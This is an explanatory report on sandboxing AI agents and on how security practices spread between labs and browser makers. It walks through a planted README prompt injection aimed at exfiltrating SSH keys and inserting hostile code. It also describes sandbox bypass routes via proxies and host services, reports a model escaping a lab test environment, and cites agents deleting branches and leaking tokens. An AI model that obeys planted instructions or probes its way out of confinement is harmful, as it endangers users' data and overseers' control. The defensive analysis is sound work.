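# Sandboxing as a possible industry standard for AI agent security, and how such practices spread between AI labs

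## What sandboxing an AI agent means and what would make it a standard

Sandboxing is a computer security technique in which a program runs inside an environment that technically limits what it can read, change or contact. Programmers have long used it for software they do not fully trust, and web browsers are a familiar example. AI companies now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or browse the web, with little human approval of each step. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), offer these agents to customers and also run them in their own training, testing and research.

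Whether customers, rivals and governments are coming to expect sandboxing from every serious developer depends partly on what a sandbox stops, because it is hard to demand a practice when nobody can say how strong it is.

### What an agent does, and why approval wears out

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A program on the developer's computer sends the request and some of the project's files to the model, which replies with a command. The program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then picks the next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. Without further limits, each command runs with the developer's permissions, so the agent can open whatever the developer can, including other projects and saved passwords, and can contact any server on the internet.

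Most harm caused by AI agents is not sabotage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites incidents from an internal log in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. The company attributes these to overeagerness and lists three other causes of harm: honest mistakes, a model pursuing a goal of its own, and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and the agent follows them. This works because the user's request and the contents of the web page both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

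The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask permission before it acts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally worked this way. It could read files but needed the user's approval before changing one or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced its sandbox. But people stop reading what they approve, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each coding session, replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about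 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Developers may well be more vigilant than those numbers suggest, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated checker, and paid testers in a practice environment have less to lose than developers on their own machines. But outside research found similar inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Their code review may not catch a harmful action, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

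Even users who read approval prompts carefully often have too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompts show commands, while users need to know their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent.

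A sandbox limits what an AI agent's actions can reach, so commands that stay within those limits can run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its own use. Fewer prompts give firms a commercial reason to build sandboxes, besides security.

### How the limits work

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox enforces its rules on these calls, so the rules apply regardless of how a command is worded or why the agent runs it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends rules that restrict the agent's view of the filesystem, limit its network access, and withhold credentials unless someone has explicitly granted them.

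Filesystem isolation limits which files a program can read or change, and it works differently across operating systems. Apple's macOS has a facility informally called Seatbelt. Chromium, an open-source browser project that also uses it, describes a Seatbelt policy as a short program declaring which resources a process and its children may use. On Linux, a common tool is bubblewrap. As Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* explains, it starts a command in an empty filesystem, to which the caller adds chosen folders, some of them read-only. The command cannot see any other folders. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, leaves the filesystem in place and lets a process give up its own rights to parts of it. The process can add more restrictions later but can never remove existing ones, according to Salaün's *Landlock* (2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, found Seatbelt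 and bubblewrap in the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Network isolation, which limits the computers a program can contact, needs an extra component. Landlock's network rules apply to ports, the numbered channels of a connection, and can't distinguish between websites because nearly all ordinary web traffic uses the same port. Bubblewrap can cut off the network, but it has no policy for individual sites, as *Sandlock* (2026) notes. Developers therefore block every route out of the sandbox except a local connection to a proxy, a small relay program running outside it. The proxy checks the name of each requested site against a list. It passes the traffic on if the name is listed, and otherwise refuses or asks the user.

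Both limits have to cover the command the agent runs and any programs that command starts. Installing a software library, for instance, can run a series of scripts written by strangers. Operating systems handle this by making each new process inherit the restrictions of the process that started it, so an agent cannot get around a rule by writing a script and running that instead.

Only processes started from inside the sandbox inherit its restrictions, though. If a sandboxed command can send a request to a service already running outside, the service carries out the request with its own, broader permissions. Docker, a popular tool for running software in containers, is one such service. According to *Sandboxing*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, access to Docker's control channel in effect gives the agent control of the host machine.

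### One planted instruction

An example shows how the two limits differ. A developer downloads a project and asks an agent to get it running. The project's README file contains a paragraph telling AI agents to send the developer's SSH key (a file that gives access to other servers) to an outside address, send the project's password file there too, add a command to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and insert a few malicious lines into the project's code. In this example, the model obeys. The file rule allows reading and writing in the project folder but nowhere else among the developer's files. The network rule allows connections only to the site from which the project downloads its libraries.

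| Instruction | Filesystem isolation alone | Network isolation alone | Both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Send the SSH key | Fails: the key is unreadable | Fails: the agent reads the key but cannot send it | Fails |
| Send the project's password file | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Add a command to the terminal's startup file | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Insert hostile code into the project | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

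Network isolation alone is not enough, because a command added to the startup file runs outside the sandbox, with full internet access, when the developer later opens a new terminal. It can then send out the SSH key that the proxy protected the day before. Filesystem isolation alone is also not enough, because the agent can send out anything it is allowed to read.

That gap widens when the file rule is looser than the one assumed here. Anthropic's documentation describes a default that confines writing to the project folder but lets commands read nearly the whole computer. Under that rule, a command can read the SSH key, and only the proxy can stop it from sending the key to the attacker. But if a developer allows a broad site such as github.com, an agent can upload data there. Anthropic's built-in proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic,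 so a program can sometimes name a permitted site and reach a different one.

Even together, the two limits can't stop the fourth instruction, because the agent's job is to change the project. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that any set-up that lets the agent write to the project folder also lets it modify the code there. When the developer later runs the program outside the sandbox, the hostile lines run with full rights. The remaining defence is for a person or another program to read the changes.

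### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

With Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock, the agent's programs still run on the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape the sandbox. Stronger types of isolation share less with the host.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. The substitute handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. According to gVisor's developers, an attacker would therefore have to break both. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own full kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. Amazon built Firecracker to run different customers' code in microVMs on the same servers.

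In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) counted how many of Linux's roughly 350 system calls each of the three types may make to the host kernel, and how many lines of host kernel code ran during a set of test tasks.

| Isolation | Kernel that serves the program | System calls allowed to the host | Host kernel lines run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Linux container | The host's | All but 44 | 90,595 |
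| gVisor | A substitute on the host | 53 (68 with host networking) | 91,161 |
| Firecracker microVM | Its own | 36 | 77,392 |

Ranked by system calls, containers are the weakest, gVisor is far stricter and microVMs are slightly stricter than gVisor. The ranking is less clear when measured by how much host code each one runs. gVisor ran about as much as a container, and all three ran more than an ordinary program with no isolation, which ran 63,163 lines. The system call count is probably the better guide to risk, because an attacker can't necessarily control the host code that runs. The figures date from early 2020, and the ranking can depend heavily on the measure used.

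Security engineers mostly accept this order. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, argued for microVMs over both alternatives in a July 2026 talk, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The old objection to microVMs was their overhead, which has shrunk on servers. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reported a memory overhead below 5 megabytes and a start-up time under 125 milliseconds. Ranking a rule-based tool such as Seatbelt is harder. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) calls that a separate research question because the answer depends on the attack being considered.

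The ladder also measures only the boundary between sandbox and host, which Prasakis separates from the boundary between sandbox and internet. A microVM strengthens the first boundary, but if its network connection is open, the project's password file can leak as easily as it would from a container.

### What would count as a standard

The word "standard" can mean three things. A de facto standard is a practice that firms are expected to follow because nearly everyone does, with no law or formal document behind it. A formal standard is a written specification from a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that products can be checked against. Following it is usually voluntary. A legal duty comes from a statute, a regulator or a court, and ignoring it carries a penalty. A practice can move from one kind to another. Adobe's PDF was the de facto format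 for sharing documents for years before ISO adopted it as a formal standard in 2008, and no general law obliges anyone to use it. A legal duty can also require "reasonable security" without naming any technique.

For sandboxing, five steps lie between a feature that exists and a practice that binds:

1. The sandbox is offered.
2. It is on by default.
3. It cannot be off without the operator knowing.
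4. Its strength is measured and comparable.
5. Buyers, insurers or regulators treat its absence as a fault.

Tools can offer a sandbox without most people using it. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) ran them in a sandbox. Among those who had never used one, 60% had not considered it. The sample is small and drawn from Prasakis's own circles, but a third of it worked in security, so if anything it should lean towards cautious users. Defaults matter because they also apply to people who never consider sandboxing.

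The third step is needed because a default can still fail without the operator noticing. The operator is the person or organisation answerable for running the agent. Landlock's official sample code prints an error and continues unprotected if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, which is sensible for software that must run on old machines but makes for a poor security guarantee. Similarly, Anthropic's documentation describes a default under which Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start. A warning doesn't help when an agent is working overnight with nobody at the screen, so in that case it is safer for the agent to refuse to start.

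Measurement is needed to distinguish a strong sandbox from one that a firm announces or ships without effective restrictions. A sandbox that lets an agent reach a hundred sites and read the whole disk would still count as a sandbox on a checklist. To compare two products, a buyer would need results from the same attacks under the same assumptions, including which files and sites each configuration leaves open. A formal standard could help most here by supplying a common test.

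At the fifth step, firms start to face consequences for leaving out the sandbox. Sandboxing becomes a de facto standard if buyers reject unsandboxed agents, or a legal duty if a regulator can penalize firms that don't use it. The steps can happen out of order. For example, a regulator could require sandboxes before anyone can compare them, and firms could then comply with weak ones.

### Two settings, two scores

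A lab's position on this scale can differ between the agents it sells and the agents it runs itself. Customers operate the agents they buy, and they can choose another product. Outsiders can read the documentation and sometimes the source code, and they can test the sandbox by attacking it. When a lab builds and runs an agent for its own use, the model may be unreleased and have weaker safeguards, and outsiders learn mostly what the lab chooses to disclose. There is also no buyer to treat a missing sandbox as a fault, so the fifth step depends on insurers, regulators and perhaps business partners.

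The dangers also differ. A customer's agent mostly needs protection from text planted by other people and from its own mistakes. An agent in a lab's security test may be told to find and exploit weaknesses, with a great deal of computing power behind it, and the sandbox around it has weaknesses too. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in an internal download service that the company had deliberately connected to the sandbox, according to The Stack, and the microVM design that Bhardwaj had described was not at fault. A customer could not have learned about the connection to that service from a high score for the product. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a sandboxed program may exploit a service within its reach, and adds that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

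## How security practices spread between rival firms: theory and the case of web browsers

Diffusion research studies how a practice or technology spreads from its first users to everyone else. Sociologists and economists developed it by studying cases such as schools, hospitals and family planning in Korean villages. Much the same question arises when one AI lab puts a sandbox around its agents. Rivals are free to ignore it, and those that follow may copy the restrictions or just the word "sandbox".

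Web browsers are a good test of the theories. Starting in 2006, competing browser makers confined web page code, which had previously run with all of the user's rights, even though no law required them to.

### Why rivals come to resemble one another

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) tried to explain why organisations in the same field end up so alike. It argued that market competition was no longer the main cause, and described three other processes. Under coercive pressure, an organisation changes because someone it depends on, such as a government, demands it. Under mimetic pressure, it copies others because it cannot tell what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

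AI labs plausibly face all of these. A bank can refuse to buy an agent that has no sandbox, and security engineers change jobs and attend the same conferences. Imitation is especially likely because sandboxes are hard to compare, and a lab that cannot measure how strong its sandbox is has little to guide it except what a respected rival does. The theory therefore predicts that labs will settle on similar designs before anyone has good evidence that those designs are best. The theory would look wrong if labs with the same customers and the same pool of engineers kept very different designs for years. It would also look wrong if labs changed designs mainly when a public test showed that another one was stronger, since ordinary competition would explain that.

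Powell (2023), in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, said that where competition is fierce and punishes poor performance, organisations in the same niche become similar even without the three pressures, which matter mostly in other markets. AI labs compete fiercely, but mostly over what their models can do. If few customers choose an agent for its sandbox, the theory could fit the labs' security practices even though it fits their models badly. Powell also listed objections to the original paper, including that it doesn't explain what happens when the pressures conflict. They could easily conflict at an AI lab, where security staff may want tight limits and customers may want an agent that can install anything.

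It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, notes that many researchers treated similarity between organisations as a cause of diffusion, whereas the original theory treated it as a possible result. Similarity doesn't prove copying either, because labs that all sell sandboxed agents may each have adopted sandboxing independently. To show copying, one would want to know which lab adopted it first, what the others knew at the time, and whether they reused the first lab's code or design.

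### What makes a practice easy to adopt

The sociologist Everett Rogers argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) that an innovation spreads faster if it is clearly better than what people have, fits the way they already work, is simple, can be tried on a small scale and has results that others can see.

Security measures often do badly on this list because their benefit is an attack that never happens. Rogers called such measures preventive innovations and thought they spread slowly. Agent sandboxes are unusual because they also remove approval prompts, which users notice on the first day. A sandbox around a lab's internal experiments lacks this benefit and is invisible to outsiders. Rogers's account therefore predicts quick adoption in products and slow adoption inside labs. It would count against his account if internal sandboxes spread just as quickly, or if labs rushed to adopt limits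 that only slowed their users down. The prediction has to be made in advance, because with five properties and a handful of labs, someone can explain almost any result afterwards by deciding which property mattered most.

Economists add that a practice can become more valuable as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models products with this feature, such as telephones. In the model, a customer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that customer with no one else on the network, *y* is the number of people the customer expects to be on it, and *v*(*y*) is the value of having them there. Each extra person adds less value than the one before. If two firms' products work together, *y* includes the customers of both firms. Otherwise it includes only the customers of the firm selling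 the product.

This gives large and small firms different interests. Suppose one firm has 80 customers and its rival has 20. Making their products compatible expands the large firm's network from 80 to 100 and the small firm's from 20 to 100, so the small firm benefits much more. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make society better off. Small or weak firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would make society worse off.

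A sandbox is barely a network product, because one developer's isolation gets no stronger when another developer turns theirs on. Katz and Shapiro's model fits the sandbox's rules better, since a company that uses agents from three labs would rather write its list of permitted sites and folders once and have a single test that covers all three. The model suggests that the market leader will keep its own format while smaller labs push for a common one. It would be evidence against this if the leader helped its rivals adopt a neutral format. Giving away its own format would be harder to interpret, because the leader might be trying to make everyone else depend on it.

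Economists disagree about how much to trust this kind of model. Farrell and Klemperer concluded in a later survey that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often. Margolis argues that economists have modelled network externalities badly and that ownership and contracts can solve many of the supposed problems. If Margolis is right, a few large customers could write a common format into their contracts, and the labs' preferences would matter less.

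### Thresholds, and five imaginary labs

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers an explanation for why a practice sometimes spreads through a whole industry and sometimes stops at one firm. The explanation requires only small differences in people's thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before that person will do it too.

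Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a troublemaker.

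Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share taking part at time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], and the process stops once *F*(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with moving attention from the average level of interest in a group to how that interest is distributed.

The same reasoning works for AI labs. In an example with invented numbers, sandboxing costs each of five labs 10 units. Each lab gets a private benefit, such as fewer accidents, and the size of this benefit differs between labs. A lab also gains 2 units for every rival that has already adopted sandboxing, because buyers start to expect it and more engineers know how to build it. A lab adopts sandboxing if its total benefit at least covers the cost.

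| Lab | Private benefit | Rivals that have adopted | Total benefit | Adopts? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | 11 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| E | 1 | 4 | 9 | No |

Labs A, B, C and D adopt in turn, but E does not. If A's private benefit falls from 11 to 9, the average across the five labs drops only from 6 to 5.6, yet no lab adopts. B, C and D are as willing to follow another lab as before, but A no longer adopts first.

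Suppose a regulator or an insurer now imposes a penalty of 1 on any lab without a sandbox. In the original case, E now adopts too, because adopting is no worse for it than refusing. The penalty has a much larger effect when A's benefit is 9. No lab adopted in that case before, but the penalty leads A to adopt, which leads B to adopt, and so on until all five labs have adopted.

Free code instead lowers the cost of adoption. If A publishes its sandbox and this cuts the other labs' cost from 10 to 9, then E adopts as well. But if A's benefit is only 9, the lower cost for later adopters gives A no reason to build the sandbox, because A would still have to pay the full 10.

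Secrecy can also stop the chain. If B adopts without telling anyone, C counts only one rival, gets a total of 8 and stays out, and so do D and E. Granovetter discusses this problem as pluralistic ignorance, in which enough people may have acted to persuade the next person, but that person doesn't know it.

The model is of little use if people aren't responding to each other. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas at once because it has started to rain. If several labs ship sandboxes within days of the same widely reported attack, they may likewise be responding to the attack rather than to each other. A sequence in which each lab moves after studying the previous one is better evidence for thresholds.

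Even then, it would be circular to infer a lab's threshold from its place in the order of adoption and then use that threshold to explain its place. Granovetter suggests predicting thresholds from other characteristics, and describes David Dozier's attempt to do so with data on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds using data from 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The method beat ordinary regression only when the equations for predicting thresholds explained more than half of the variation in them, and some of the characteristics in those equations could not have been measured beforehand.

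There are too few frontier labs to repeat this exercise, and chance also affects what happens in small groups. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where thresholds were evenly spread, about 51% of them would produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. With five labs, the outcome may depend heavily on whether one of them happens to be like A.

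### Adoption in name only

The example assumes that a lab either has a sandbox or doesn't. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) studied organisations that adopt a practice on paper while their daily work goes on much as before, which they called decoupling. They argued that an organisation can benefit from looking responsible even if the practice does nothing for its work. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which protect a company from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement."

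Suppose each of the five labs can instead ship a token sandbox that costs 1. It stops no attacks, so it brings no private benefit, but buyers can't tell the difference, and the lab still gains 2 for each rival that appears to have adopted a sandbox. A still builds a real sandbox, because it gains 1 by doing so and would lose 1 on a token. B would only break even on a real sandbox and gains 1 from a token, so it ships the token. For C, D and E, the token is better still. All five labs now advertise a sandbox, but only A's works, whereas four labs had working sandboxes when labels were honest.

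Meyer and Rowan also predict that such organisations will avoid inspection, since inspectors might find that practice doesn't match the paperwork. Outsiders often take the paperwork at face value because doing so is easier. But decoupling is less likely where customers can check what they are getting. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which buyers and governments can examine one by one, with high school graduates, whose education is much harder to discredit.

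The sandbox around an agent sold to customers is closer to the car, because researchers can attack it and publish what they find, while the sandbox around a lab's internal tests is closer to the education. The theory therefore predicts that token sandboxes will be more common inside labs than in products. If labs invited outsiders to attack their internal sandboxes and fixed the faults before anyone complained, Meyer and Rowan's account would fit those labs poorly. A weak sandbox wouldn't be enough to confirm the account, because the staff may have believed it worked, and Meyer and Rowan say that people's confidence in a decoupled practice need not be fraudulent.

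### What fast following requires

A fast follower is a firm that adopts a practice soon after a rival does. The example of the five labs suggests five conditions for fast following.

For sandboxing to spread, one lab has to be willing to adopt it alone, as A is when its private benefit exceeds the full cost. The other labs need substantial private benefits too, or each will wait for enough others to adopt first, which may never happen. Copying has to be inexpensive, and adoption has to be visible so that other labs can respond to it. Buyers also have to care about sandboxing, since much of the gain from each additional adopter comes from buyers' expectations. If they care but can't tell a real sandbox from a token one, claims of sandboxing will spread faster, but effective sandboxing may spread more slowly.

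Some of these factors can substitute for others. A penalty can make up for weak interest from buyers, and courts may add to that penalty if they treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care. A very large private benefit can make up for expensive copying. But the threshold model doesn't specify how many months each step takes. That depends mostly on how much a follower has to rebuild, and the history of browsers offers evidence on this.

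### How Chrome confined web pages

Web browsers constantly run code written by strangers. In 2008, most still ran it inside a single program that had all of the user's permissions, a design that went back to the Mosaic browser of 1993. An attacker who found a serious flaw in the part of the browser that displays pages could read the user's files or install malicious software.

Microsoft was the first large browser maker to restrict what a hijacked browser could do. Internet Explorer 7's Protected Mode worked only on Windows Vista, so it reached the general public with that system in January 2007. It stopped a hijacked browser from changing most of the user's files but generally still let it read them.

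Google released Chrome in September 2008 with a stricter sandbox, on by default. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, a 2008 technical report by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes the browser's two parts. The rendering engine, which turns a page's code into an image, runs inside the sandbox. The browser kernel runs outside it, stores passwords and bookmarks, and handles files, the network and the screen. The rendering engine can access resources outside the sandbox only through the browser kernel.

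The Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained how this worked on Windows. Every running program has an access token, a sort of identity card that Windows checks before letting the program open a file. Chrome removes all privileges from the rendering engine's token and has Windows check each request twice. The second check uses a list containing only a user who never has permission to open anything, so the request always fails. Windows has no such check for the screen, keyboard and clipboard, so Chrome protects those by other means.

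To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws that had become known in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the preceding year and worked out which part of Chrome each would have been in. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run any code, 38 (about 70%) would have been in the rendering engine, inside the sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and more sandboxing would not have helped with eight of those. They had built the system they were evaluating, and they assumed that the sandbox itself would hold. They also conceded that counting flaws is an imperfect measure of security. Still, the estimate was public and based on flaws in rivals' own products, and rivals could check it.

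Chrome's sandbox could have been stricter. Researchers had already proposed browsers that isolated every website from every other, but these broke existing sites, and Barth and colleagues thought people would not use a browser that couldn't display the web. Chrome's developers visited the 500 most popular sites and fixed whatever didn't work. They also left plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox by default, with all of the user's permissions, because existing plug-ins relied on them. An attacker who found a flaw in Flash could therefore bypass the sandbox. The sandbox that reached millions of people was weaker than the best available design, but it could be on for everyone because almost nobody would notice it.

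### How long the followers took

Chrome met several of the conditions for fast following. Google was willing to do the work before most of its rivals. The private benefit was clear, since a sandbox limits the damage from flaws that developers haven't yet found. It also protects people who don't install updates, a problem that Reis, Barth and Pizano stressed in *Browser Security*. The design was also public. eWeek, a trade publication, called Chrome's architecture its most intriguing security feature and told readers where to find the technical report.

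The sandbox's code was open, and the Chromium Blog said that it was "not tied to Google Chrome" and that other projects with "a compatible multi-process architecture" could easily use it. Software with such an architecture is already divided into separate programs that can have different permissions. Chrome's main rivals were not built that way, so they could not reuse the code as easily.

Apple's Safari began displaying pages in a separate, sandboxed process in July 2011, almost three years after Chrome's launch, using the sandbox in Apple's own operating system. Mozilla started dividing Firefox into several processes in 2009, but many add-ons relied on everything running in a single process, and the work stalled for a long time. A sandbox around web pages reached ordinary Firefox users in stages between late 2016 and mid-2017, more than eight years after Chrome's launch. Mozilla built the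 Windows version with Chromium's code, which had been free to use throughout that period.

Adobe was the quickest of these borrowers, though its product was a document viewer rather than a browser. Reader X, released in November 2010, drew on Chromium's sandbox. This suggests that the sandbox itself did not slow adoption. Mozilla was delayed by the changes it had to make to its browser before a sandbox could fit.

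Isolating websites from each other took longer still. Barth and colleagues had left this out of their design's aims, so a hijacked rendering engine could collect the user's cookies for every site. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a type of processor flaw that could let one page read another's data if they shared a process. Later that year, Chrome switched on site isolation, which gives each website its own process, for nearly all desktop users. Firefox followed in December 2021. Spectre threatened every browser at once, like the rain in Weber's example, which shows that firms can respond to a shared threat years apart.

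Public hacking contests made the differences in security between browsers visible. At Pwn2Own, an annual contest that began in 2007, researchers win money for breaking into fully updated software. In 2009 they broke Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari, but Chrome survived and was not broken there until 2012. Agent sandboxes still lack a simple public comparison like this, based on attacks on competing products under the same rules.

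It is less clear that the contests made any browser maker move faster. Contestants hacked Firefox in 2009 and again in 2010, but it went without a sandbox for years afterwards. The organisers left Firefox out in 2016, saying they wanted to focus on browsers with serious recent security improvements. Mozilla began releasing its sandbox later that year, but had started work on it long before. The contests probably made lacking a sandbox more embarrassing but did little to reduce the work of adding one.

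The browser history best fits the theories in which cost plays a large part. Imitation under uncertainty explains less, since Chrome's rivals could read a detailed account of what the sandbox did and why, yet two of them still took three and eight years to adopt sandboxing. There is also little sign of adoption in name only, perhaps because anyone could download a browser and attack it. But the history covers too few companies to show whether three or eight years is a normal delay.

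### Where agents differ from browsers

Agents should be easier to sandbox than Firefox was. A coding agent already runs its commands as separate programs, and operating systems already supply the tools to confine them, so a lab doesn't have to rebuild its product first. If sandboxing spread slowly between browsers mainly because it was hard to copy, labs could follow each other in months.

A strict sandbox is much harder to impose on an AI agent than on a browser's rendering engine. Chrome's rendering engine turns a web page into an image, which it can do without opening any of the user's files. An agent is useful because it opens files, runs programs and contacts other computers. Chrome's developers could remove nearly all of the rendering engine's permissions without users noticing. A developer whose agent loses the same permissions will notice immediately and may switch the sandbox off.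 Agents may therefore get weak sandboxes quickly but strict ones only slowly, or not at all.

Chrome's original sandbox also lacked network isolation, which agents need as well as file protection. It kept a hijacked page away from the user's files, but the rendering engine could still fetch any web address through the browser kernel. Barth and colleagues accepted that an attacker could use this to reach servers behind a company's firewall.

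Browser and agent sandboxes also face different attackers. A malicious web page contains an attack that a person prepared in advance, whereas an agent can examine its surroundings, try something, read the error message and try something else. It may do this merely because the sandbox blocks its task. A sandbox that has withstood years of prepared attacks may therefore fail against a capable model with hours to explore it.

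The comparison with browsers is weakest for the agents that labs run internally. Anyone could download Chrome, and contestants at Pwn2Own attacked the same program the public used, whereas a lab's training environment is closed to outsiders. A lab may still have strong private reasons to build a good sandbox there, especially after an accident.

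## How AI labs copied one another's practices, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic published a frontier safety framework, a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. In November 2024, it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI models to outside tools such as databases, calendars and code repositories. OpenAI and Google later published their own frameworks and adopted MCP.

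These cases are closer to agent sandboxing than browsers are, because they involve the same companies. The main difference between them is that a framework restricts the company that publishes it, while the protocol makes the products of a company that adopts it more useful. If companies are quicker to copy practices that benefit them and are easy to adopt, the protocol should have spread faster than the frameworks and changed less as it spread.

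### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause.

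Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards. It considered this a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

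The AI Seoul Summit opened four days later. Sixteen companies signed its Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

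| Company | First published framework | Months after Anthropic |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver, Magic | Mid-2024 | About 10 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) | February 2025 | About 17 |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | 18 at most |

The spread then stopped. METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025, and the December update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still lists twelve. Ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four later ones had published a policy. The pledge carried no penalty for missing the deadline. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung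 had published a framework for on-device AI.

### Similar outlines, different contents

METR compared the twelve policies and recorded which of them contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
| :- | :- |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company applies the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
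| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

Promises that could stop a product are less common than promises to review and update the policy, which take little effort. Nearly all the policies cover protecting model weights, even though it is expensive, probably because the weights are among a lab's most valuable property. The count shows only whether a policy covers a subject, so a vague condition for halting development counts as much as a strict one.

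The leading labs' thresholds for biological weapons are similar, but they differ enough that a model could cross one lab's threshold and stay below another's. Anthropic's applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's applies to meaningful help for "novice" users, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is based on how much expected harm the model adds, in set scenarios, when people with low to medium resources use it.

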